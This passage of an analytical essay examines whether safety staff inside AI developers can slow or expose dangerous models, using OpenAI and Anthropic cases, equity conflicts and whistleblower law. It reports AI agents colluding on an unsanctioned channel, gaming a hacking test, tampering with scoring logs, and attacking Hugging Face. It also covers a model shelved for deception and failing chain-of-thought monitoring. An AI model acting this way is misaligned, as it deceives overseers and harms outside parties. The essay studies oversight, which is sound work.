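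Support from the company's leaders mattered more than the promise of computing power. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. Most of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting computing power after that, though one said the trouble had existed from the start. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over chips. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other jobs.

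OpenAI said it was folding the researchers into its wider research division, as Goldman (2024) also reported. Holmes made a case for this in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, while granting that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit with the people building the models hear about problems sooner, which would help with the information problem. But they lose their own budget and a leader whose job is to fight for it.

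Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they wanted rigorous testing of the models under development, with a tight feedback loop, more than theories about how to make future models safe. Tests of that kind stopped a release two years later.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, OpenAI found that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was about to finish. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as required by its Preparedness Framework, the company's written policy on dangerous capabilities.

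OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the models were behaving as intended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then argued that the safeguards were now strong enough, and the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

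On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). In alignment tests it had been more deceptive than its predecessors and more willing to go beyond its task without checking back. OpenAI acted on concerns its own researchers had raised, according to Beaumont (2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The week before the announcement, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission.

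Scrapping Astra 6.1 hurt OpenAI commercially. The decision came a day before the company's annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited the company for the decision but thought a private company should not be making such decisions at all.

### Where the leverage came from

| | Superalignment, 2023–24 | GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 |
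|---|---|---|
| What staff needed | A large share of the chips, every quarter | One decision not to release |
| What they could show | Arguments about future systems | Test results for a model due out within weeks |
| Written rules | A public promise that nobody had defined | A demand for alignment evidence, with fuller rules still in draft |
| Support at the top | A cofounder who lost his influence | A chief executive calling for a slowdown |
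| Outside pressure | Mostly after the team had collapsed | Attacks by the company's own agents, press coverage, a White House meeting the next day |

Two cases from one company, with nearly everything different between them, can't separate these causes cleanly. But the details give some clues.

Formal authority probably explains less of the decision than it seems to. Jain explained the decision, but Beaumont and Jackson both describe it as the company's, and neither suggests that Jain's team could have blocked the release alone. The Preparedness Framework had forced a slowdown in August over hacking, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on alignment, where OpenAI had said that month that it needed to go beyond the framework. On the day of the shelving, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues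 any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify such practices. So the company's leaders were more likely choosing to accept their staff's findings than following a rule.

Clear rules can still help staff who have little power. Because nobody had defined OpenAI's 20% compute commitment, the Superalignment team couldn't prove in any given quarter that the company had broken it. A threshold that a model either meets or misses is much harder to reinterpret.

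Leadership support seems to have been decisive in both cases, but Altman's support was recent. He had told *The New Yorker* that he was out of tune with much of traditional AI safety, Tech Brew reports, but by late September he was calling for a slowdown and warning that companies lacked adequate safeguards. The safety researchers' arguments were years old, but that summer OpenAI's own agents attacked another company and entered government systems, and the public knew about it. It looks as if outside pressure changed the leaders' minds, and they then listened to their staff. Fortune (2026) also ties the pause in training to the Hugging Face attack.

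Some of the pressure worked against caution. Rivals stood to gain from any delay, and Jackson notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so safety staff and sales staff had some of the same reasons to hold it back, much as the commenters on Shlegeris's essay had recommended.

The staff's contribution was still significant. They had to design the tests, run them on an unreleased model and report a bad result just before a launch. Outsiders were slower. On the day OpenAI shelved that model, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. That report also counts against the insiders, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier,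 under much the same pressure.

The shelving didn't change OpenAI's direction, either. The company said it would build future versions on the same underlying model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The staff won a delay of some weeks. As in the invented example of response times, even a short delay can be valuable in a fast takeoff, but only if somebody uses the time.

The speed of the reaction matters too. About ten weeks passed between the July attack and the shelving, which would be quick enough in a six-month jump, but a one-month jump would be over before the pressure built up. A secret project might face no pressure unless one of its systems attacked someone who noticed.

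In a fast takeoff, safety staff would also need influence over internal models, because a company can still use a model it refuses to release. OpenAI's August measures are closer to what insiders would need. When the new monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also listed alignment tests and close monitoring as part of internal deployment.

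These measures are expensive and interrupt colleagues' work, so Shlegeris's ten could never have introduced them. OpenAI adopted them after its agents had attacked another company, and by its own account they brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Ordinary staff have real authority in their power to pause a run on 30 minutes' notice, but the company's leaders granted that power and could withdraw it during a jump if they decided that the delays were too great.

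## How employment can bend judgement and speech

A safety researcher who has the authority to pause a training run may still choose not to. Premise 4 in the case for working inside requires both that insiders can act and that they will, but a job may change what people believe or are willing to say.

Capture happens when people meant to check an organisation come to share its interests or outlook. It can happen without bribes or lies. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't know how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If this is right, a captured researcher would sincerely claim to be independent, so outsiders can learn little from the claim.

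### Four routes

Money gives staff a reason to hope that a model is safe enough to sell, and it can also keep them quiet. Kahn's sources on the Superalignment team stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their shares.

Social surroundings affect judgement and speech more slowly. In the discussion under philosopher Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, an Anthropic employee listed some of the pressures, including having a secure, prestigious job, being in the know, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings or say something wrong by accident. Remmelt Ellen argues in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that long hours among people on similar pay make it hard to keep perspective. One reply to Ellen was that as an organisation's beliefs converge, persuasive staff can shift them. That's true, but a new recruit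 is only one of thousands of employees.

Companies also use contracts, approval rules and confidentiality to limit what staff may say. Among past controversies about Anthropic, Carlsmith mentions secret non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company. Someone who keeps quiet under such an agreement may still think the company is dangerous. This isn't strictly capture, but outsiders who hear no criticism can't tell whether people have been captured or are only keeping quiet.

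Who joins and leaves a company can change its outlook even if no individual changes their mind. If half of a 20-person team is seriously worried about misalignment and six of the worried people resign, the worried share falls from 50% to 29%. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2024, when Sutskever and Leike left and the company dispersed their team. In hiring, Anthropic has tried to favour applicants who care more about the work than the money, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Fore, 2026). This should weaken the influence of money, but it could also fill the company with people who already believe in its mission.

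### Rogero's case against joining

Joe Rogero, who tells software engineers never to work at a frontier developer, argued in June 2025 that these companies are under overwhelming pressure to build stronger models, and that this pressure "can distort everything lab employees think, do, and say". He expects most of the work of their safety researchers to help or excuse the building of the next model and to leave the hardest problems of alignment alone, though he doesn't expect managers to force them into other work. He argues that companies keep the research that helps them build stronger models and neglect the rest. On this account, a researcher could keep every opinion they arrived with and still spend their time on whichever parts of safety also improve the product.

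Rogero thinks an insider who wanted to change a company's course would have to gain a position of influence, avoid capture on the way up, push the company against its economic incentives, and survive the backlash long enough to make a difference. He believes people have already tried this and that "the incentives won". He cites the experience of Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the number of safety-minded people who have left OpenAI.

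Those departures are ambiguous. People who resign over safety haven't been captured, or they would have stayed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra also counts against the claim that pressure distorts everything. But it fits Rogero's narrower point about the direction of research, because a company has a use for safety tests on a model it is about to sell. Neither the departures nor the shelving shows what staff would do about a model the company never meant to sell.

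### Carlsmith's terms

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and specifically the document that describes how the model should behave. He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy writing about the risks of advanced AI. Restrictions on speech were one of his main worries, so he negotiated terms before he started:

- Anthropic must approve public writing that is specifically about his work there.
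- He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself.
- He keeps the communications team informally updated about the AI-related writing he plans.

The essay itself is some evidence that the terms give him real freedom. He showed it to Anthropic before publishing it, and in it he puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He also writes that Anthropic may one day need to drop out of the race, and that he wishes he were more confident that it would. According to a commenter, several other employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

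However, Carlsmith needs permission to describe what he sees in his own work, the subject on which an insider's account would be most valuable. The terms let him say what he thinks about AI risk in general, but he could do that before. He also expects some informal pressure, and he knows that confidential information and a busy schedule may keep him from writing. If he can't write roughly as much as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

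Carlsmith responds to the danger that the job will change his views by noting that he published many of them beforehand and will keep talking to people who disagree with the company. He refuses to promise that his views won't move towards his colleagues'. This is reasonable, since he took the job partly to learn, but neither he nor his readers will have a simple way to tell whether a change in his views comes from learning or from bias caused by working there.

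Another commenter wrote that many Anthropic staff seemed to agree with Carlsmith's gloomier statements, but the company's lobbying didn't appear to reflect them. The commenter thought staff could plausibly help change this by speaking out and by raising the subject with the policy team, provided the team values their views.

### The dispute over shares

The longest argument under the essay was about equity, the shares that make up a large part of pay at these companies. A critic Carlsmith calls Adam asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking any. Adam thought that anyone evaluating Claude should make sure they won't "lose huge sums of money" if they conclude that further training or deployment is unsafe. He thought people who influence risk assessments would ideally sell their other AI investments too, but that shares in their own company are worse because their decisions affect its value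 much more.

The Anthropic employee who had listed the social pressures holds shares and disagreed. The employee wrote that pledging half of them to charity had been an easy decision, in which the effect on personal wealth barely figured. Money also never seemed to come to mind when the employee argued internally for things that would cost the company. The employee added that someone steered by the shares would have put far more effort into avoiding tax. The employee's main point was that colleagues and surroundings distort beliefs much more than shares do, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco has perhaps ten times the effect of holding shares.

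Somebody replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not thinking about money is poor evidence of not being swayed by it. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim. Another commenter granted that social pressure might well be stronger, but concluded that staff should refuse the shares and also plan how to resist their colleagues' influence. This seems right, because having a large bias doesn't justify keeping a smaller one that is easier to remove.

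A better argument for holding shares is that someone who says "this will cost me money too" may convince colleagues more easily than someone with nothing to lose. The commenter who raised this thought it worked only inside the company, because outsiders often dismiss warnings of extinction as advertising.

Shares can also pay for good causes. The employee's pledge was legally binding, and Anthropic matches such gifts. Early employees could get three shares' worth from the company for each one they gave, on up to half of their equity, and later ones could get one for one on up to a quarter. The effect for every $100 of shares is:

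| Employee | Keeps | Charities get | Total that depends on the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Later employee who pledges a quarter | $75 | $50 | $125 |
| Early employee who pledges half | $50 | $200 | $250 |

A pledge therefore reduces the private motive and increases the charitable one. Early employees who care as much about the charities as about their own bank balance have two and a half times as much at stake in Anthropic's success after pledging as before. The employee conceded that pledged money still causes bias, but argued that one person's pledge adds little to it, since colleagues' much larger holdings would go to similar causes anyway. This is a good defence of the individual, but it also implies that the whole group shares a strong reason to want the company to do well.

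Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, and said that a cash salary creates one too, because people may avoid making trouble to protect it. But he wasn't willing to turn down so much money casually. He gave weight to donations, as well as to security, family and the freedom to choose his next job. He decided to accept the shares for the time being and to reconsider if his role changed. He was perhaps the most candid person in the exchange, since he didn't claim purely charitable motives.

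A commenter gave the strongest reason to worry that owning shares can bias even decent people. Nobody can measure AI risk well, so it will rarely be obvious that a particular decision endangers humanity, and honourable people are prone to rationalise when the evidence is unclear. For example, someone with a financial stake in Anthropic could unknowingly interpret the ambiguous evidence on how much AI had sped up its work in the way that suits them.

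### What the flotation changed

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its 5,300 employees then held about $232 billion in shares, Fore reports, an average of roughly $44 million each. The typical employee probably has much less, because at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more.

The flotation has given staff more to lose by speaking up, but it has also made it easier for them to leave. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). If a researcher with the average holding sold the full 10%, and news of a dangerous model then took 10% off the share price, that researcher would lose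 about $4 million. But the first sale would have brought in more than $4 million before tax, which is enough for most people to live without the job.

Many Anthropic employees may leave. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day trading began. Whether an exodus would weaken safety work depends on who goes. If the early, safety-minded recruits cash out and leave first, the remaining staff will quickly become less safety-minded on average.

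The company has already accepted Adam's principle for some of its overseers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file before selling shares to the public, describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, as a body of "financially disinterested trustees". Staff who assess risk don't have to meet this standard. Employees other than the founders also receive a special class of share that carries votes on a few matters but no financial rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, people with billions of dollars at stake can outvote the trustees, whom the company chose for having no financial interest.

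Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. The company did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but only briefly, in Mowshowitz's view. He reads the filing as committing Anthropic to automate AI research, which it considers necessary to keep up with its rivals, and to slow down only if the whole industry does. An employee who calls for Anthropic to stop alone during a fast takeoff would now be opposing a plan that the company has presented to its shareholders, who include most of the employee's colleagues.

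### Evidence from auditors

Nobody has run an experiment on whether owning shares in an AI company biases the judgement of its safety staff. The closest evidence comes from research on auditors, who also judge the organisations that pay them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four biggest American firms five difficult accounting cases that the rules didn't clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. If the employer made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

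The employer was imaginary and nobody's pay depended on the answer. The consent form was even titled "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put people on their guard. But most of the auditors in both groups rejected most of the accounts, so working for the company changed some close calls but not most judgements. A second measure, the auditors' own valuations, differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

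In a later experiment, the same researchers had volunteers act as agents for the buyer or seller of a fictional company. The agents gave an opinion in public, then a private valuation that earned them extra money if it came close to the figure set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. Their private valuations still favoured their own side, which suggests that they believed what they had said in public. This is relevant to speech rules as well as pay, because a safety researcher who spends years giving the company's position in public may come to believe it.

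The best evidence that changing who pays can help comes from a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution, often at prices too low to cover the cost of taking readings. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants over two years. For 233 of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent experts recheck a random 20% of their visits. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. The new system made reports far more truthful, and the plants it covered then polluted less.

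A separate part of the trial raised government inspections from about two a year to about four. Inspectors cited more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly, perhaps because several steps still remained before any punishment.

These results carry over in part. Auditors and Anthropic researchers both have to make unclear judgements about whoever pays them, and the researchers have far more at stake than an auditor reading a made-up case. A developer, though, has commercial reasons to want accurate news about its models, while the Gujarat plants had little reason to want an honest reading. The remedy carries over less well. Rechecking works for smoke because a second expert can measure the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument like that for misalignment, so there would be little basis for paying an accuracy bonus. The finding that carries over best is that some bias appears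 even when people know they are being tested for it, which makes the employee's confidence about shares hard to accept.

### Whether remedies could work in time

Paying safety staff in cash would remove their direct stake in the share price. Carlsmith distinguishes several versions, including paying everyone in cash, or only safety staff, at the same total value as before. If a company left out the shares without replacing their value, safety jobs would pay much less than other research jobs and would lose strong candidates who care about both safety and pay. Paying equal value in cash is clearly better, and a company can write it into new contracts at once. It does less for people who already own shares that they can't sell until spring, and it leaves staff dependent on a company salary. Paying them from a fund outside the company's control, like the one in Gujarat, would also address that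 dependence, but it would make them more like embedded evaluators than employees.

Binding pledges address greed but not the wish to protect money meant for charity. They also suit a fast takeoff poorly, because if one began this winter, much of the pledged money couldn't reach anyone before it ended, but the wish to protect that money would affect decisions throughout. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic, went further and moved their whole stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally. But Coefficient Giving, the funder they created, supports AI safety work, so some outside research may also come to depend on money from AI shares.

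Selling shares doesn't remove every conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* why they hadn't given up all of her shares. The decision was hers, the shares carried important votes, and his marriage meant he couldn't claim to be impartial anyway. He pointed out that his new role gave him no authority over grants. Taking decisions away from people with a conflict is a sound remedy that works immediately, but a developer can't apply it to all its safety staff without losing the reason to have them inside.

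Publishing one's views before joining, as Carlsmith did, is the only one of these measures that a researcher can finish before a jump begins, whatever its length. It gives friends and critics something to compare later statements with. Openness about a conflict may not reduce the bias, though. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that disclosing a conflict could make auditors more biased, according to Martin's summary of their article. During a takeoff, the evidence behind a change of mind would probably be confidential, and few outsiders would have time to ask about it. A researcher could make the comparison easier by writing down in advance which test results would lead them to call for a halt, which would also leave less room to reinterpret an awkward result.

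Staying ready to resign is harder to reconcile with a fast takeoff. People who join because they believe only insiders will matter have, by that belief, the strongest reason never to resign, and they can use the same reason to justify staying quiet about one more compromise. They also have to join early to be useful, so pay and colleagues can influence them for years before takeoff begins. Someone who arrived a month before takeoff would be less exposed to these influences, but would probably have too little standing to stop anything.

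## Whether insiders can warn the outside world

Insiders who can't stop a training run may still be able to tell someone who can. This is a separate reason to join a developer, and it requires less of a recruit than changing the company from within, because they don't need a budget or a senior ally. They do have to see the danger, recognise it and convince people outside.

In the earlier example of response times, outsiders spent three of their nine months finding out about the danger. A prompt warning would save most of those three months, leaving about six, just short enough for a six-month jump. If outsiders had also finished their research beforehand, they would need only the two months it takes to persuade someone with power.

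Rogero, who advises against joining, accepts that somebody should be in a position to raise the alarm, but he doubts a new recruit could do it, for three reasons. Companies will restrict key information to senior staff, and will do so more strictly as the stakes rise. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because even where the law forbids dismissal, the company can move them away from sensitive work. And there may never be a single moment when the evidence becomes plain to outsiders, so a would-be whistleblower may keep waiting until it's too late.

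### Who knows enough to warn

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had been there for four months and gave up his shares when he left (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Coxon wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing towards superintelligence, and that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

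Coxon was neither senior nor well known, so a warning can be heard without rank. But his main claim was about what his colleagues believed, which anyone who worked alongside them could have reported. He revealed no secret model or hidden test result. Rogero's point about seniority applies to more specific warnings, for example that an unreleased model has started to double the speed of research every few weeks.

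Even for specific warnings, a person's role can matter more than their rank. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn had inside knowledge of its most serious incident because their job was to investigate it. A recruit who wants to be a useful witness should therefore look for work on incidents, monitoring or risk assessment. Such a role helps much less if the jump happens in a small secret project whose leaders choose every participant.

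Rogero also notes that some people already inside say privately that they will speak out if they see imminent danger, and that a newcomer is unlikely to have better access than they do. Some invented numbers show how much the newcomer adds. If ten well-placed insiders each have a 10% chance of speaking out when it matters, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

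An eleventh person raises this to 69%. The extra four points could still justify a career if the stakes are high enough, but each further recruit adds less.

### Whether a warning can be repeated

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo, who had resigned that spring, refused to sign, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, asking companies to stop enforcing such terms and to let staff take safety concerns to their boards, regulators and independent experts.

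Kokotajlo was still giving warnings more than two years later, when he testified to the New York City Council on 5 October 2026 with Coxon and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Coxon appeared voluntarily, while the other two spoke remotely under subpoena. Coxon told the council that AI now writes most of the code at the AI companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path. Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. Kokotajlo said that the companies were poor at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse.

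A person can warn the public many times, but usually loses access to new information after leaving a company. Kokotajlo's example at the hearing was an attack by OpenAI's agents that everyone already knew about, because he had left two years before it happened. An ex-employee's knowledge may stay useful for a year or more in a slow takeoff, but it would be badly out of date within weeks in a very fast one.

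Some staff speak publicly and keep their jobs. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and Solender still described them as current employees three days after Coxon's posts. But they were giving a general opinion that the company's chief executive partly shares. Turner had less success. He told the council that he had tried to stop a Google contract with the Pentagon by sending Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures. According to Turner, Google signed while senior policy staff were still reviewing them. He went public in July, after he left.

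### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI incident of July 2026 is a better test of what insiders can reveal, because it left detailed records. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on a large number of AI agents that were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days working together to make the scoring system accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs.

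As part of this effort, agents broke into Hugging Face. METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently more to learn how the test was scored than to steal the answers. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face's account, reports that the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Kokotajlo said OpenAI took days to find out. An insider can't warn anyone about something nobody in the company has noticed, and a fast takeoff would give AI systems many more chances to act before a person looked.

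OpenAI publicly admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. It also promised to support a joint investigation. Two METR staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. In their report, copied on beSpacific (2026), they state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. OpenAI and the investigators published their reports on 26 August, though some matters remained undisclosed, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

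At least one critic thought the terms of access were far too restrictive, and wanted OpenAI to give a neutral body the access and editorial freedom that American transport accident investigators have. The public still learned much more from the inquiry than it had from any single whistleblower. The investigators could read the agents' messages, and an OpenAI employee, Tomek Korbak, was responsible for answering their technical questions.

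### The dismissals of October 2026

By 1 October OpenAI had fired Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang helped to lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. On 1 September *The Information*, a technology news site, had reported concerns that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, was harder to monitor. Developers often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this check fails if the written reasoning no longer reflects what the model is doing. Korbak had been investigating why the check had become less reliable in Astra and similar models. On 12 September Altman had publicly promised to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees.

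OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It also denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published details of what it thinks each person did.

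The researchers answered on 8 October in a letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight and advisory bodies, which they also posted online. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, give a separate account of each case:

- Korbak dealt with METR during an investigation that had no precedent, while the company was still writing its rules. He says he made every effort to follow them as they stood. He also says that OpenAI told him, but never in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.
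- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He says that he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to do so, and that she reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

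All three deny giving *The Information* its story, and say the article damaged their work on limits that all companies would accept. They also reject a rumour about a board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. Wang warned the remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

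The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. Neither side disputes that Korbak talked to METR, that Balesni shared material outside the company or that Wang could see an executive's email. They disagree about whether any of this broke a clear rule and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. Korbak's version doesn't directly contradict OpenAI's, since a company could approve of an inquiry and still object to what an employee passed on to the people conducting it.

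OpenAI says its policies were clear, but it was handling a new kind of investigation, and it hasn't said which policy anyone broke. It may have legal reasons not to publish accusations against named people. The researchers say their safety work connects the three cases, but so does the handling of confidential information, and a company whose models could be dangerous in the wrong hands has good reason to be strict about that. Without OpenAI's evidence, outsiders can't tell which account is right.

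The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the case to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of four outside groups that would work inside it. They also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is harder to check but could matter more than the loss of three people. In the invented example, ten insiders had a 65% chance of producing at least one warning. If fear halved each person's chance of speaking out from 10% to 5%, the chance of at least one warning would fall to 40%, and it would take 21 insiders to match the original chance. The researchers asked for clear rules about what staff may tell outside evaluators, which would reduce that fear whichever side is right about the firings.

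### Whether outsiders would believe the evidence

Rogero is most persuasive on clarity. Coxon's audience was enormous, but many people with the power to act were unconvinced. A senior House Democrat told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Coxon also had to say that his warning wasn't a marketing stunt.

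The Hugging Face attack was much easier to believe because it had a victim, dates and thousands of logged actions, and a company had admitted to it. People could see that OpenAI had lost control of its agents without accepting a theory about superintelligence. An insider who can show outsiders a record like that can warn them far more convincingly than one who can only offer an opinion, even a well-informed one.

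A research speed-up might leave no such record. Even people with inside access were unsure how to read the evidence about Anthropic's pace, so experts would probably disagree about a single leaked graph. Published thresholds reduce this problem. Anthropic has said in advance what counts as dramatically accelerated progress, so an insider could report that the company had crossed its own threshold without announcing it. Outsiders could check that claim without agreeing on how dangerous the threshold is.

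### What the law protects

Three sets of whistleblower rules matter most for AI companies, and they differ in who may speak and to whom. The first is in SB 53, the California law that also sets deadlines for incident reports. The second is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. The third is in the EU, where a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

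| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not law | Cover AI Act breaches since August 2026 |
| Who | Employees of frontier developers whose work is assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Workers, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of federal law, a poor response to a substantial and specific danger, or security lapses that could let someone steal AI | Breaches of the AI Act |
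| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Regulators, the Justice Department, Congress or managers | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in some cases |

SB 53 would have done little to protect the people in these cases. Coxon worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he probably didn't count as a covered employee, and SB 53 doesn't protect posts on X anyway. Korbak probably was covered, but the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. If he or his colleagues had reported a catastrophic danger to a manager and could show that this contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. They don't claim in their letter to have made such a report.

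The law is more useful to staff who plan ahead. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, so a covered employee can report a violation of the framework without proving that a catastrophe is near. The company must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An older California law protects any employee who tells a government agency or a manager about something they reasonably believe is illegal.

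Federal law has no equivalent of SB 53. Grassley's bill would protect a much wider group, including contractors, and would let them go straight to Congress, but ABC News reported in October 2026 that Congress had "proven inactive" on AI. The New York City Council is considering giving whistleblowers part of any fine that an AI company pays for breaking the law. Its speaker, Julie Menin, wants them to be "protected, rewarded and heard", according to Chen (2026), in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*. A reward might make little difference to well-paid staff. SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and if the city's fines were similar, a whistleblower who received all of one would get about 1/44 of the value of the average Anthropic employee's shares.

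EU rules give whistleblowers the most freedom to speak publicly. They normally have to report to the authorities first and give them three months to respond, or six in complicated cases, but they can go public at once if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest, an exception that seems to fit a fast takeoff. However, the AI Act largely exempts research and testing on a model before its release, so a danger in an internal model may not involve any breach to report. The whistleblower directive also works through the national laws of EU countries, so it is uncertain how much it would help a researcher in San Francisco.

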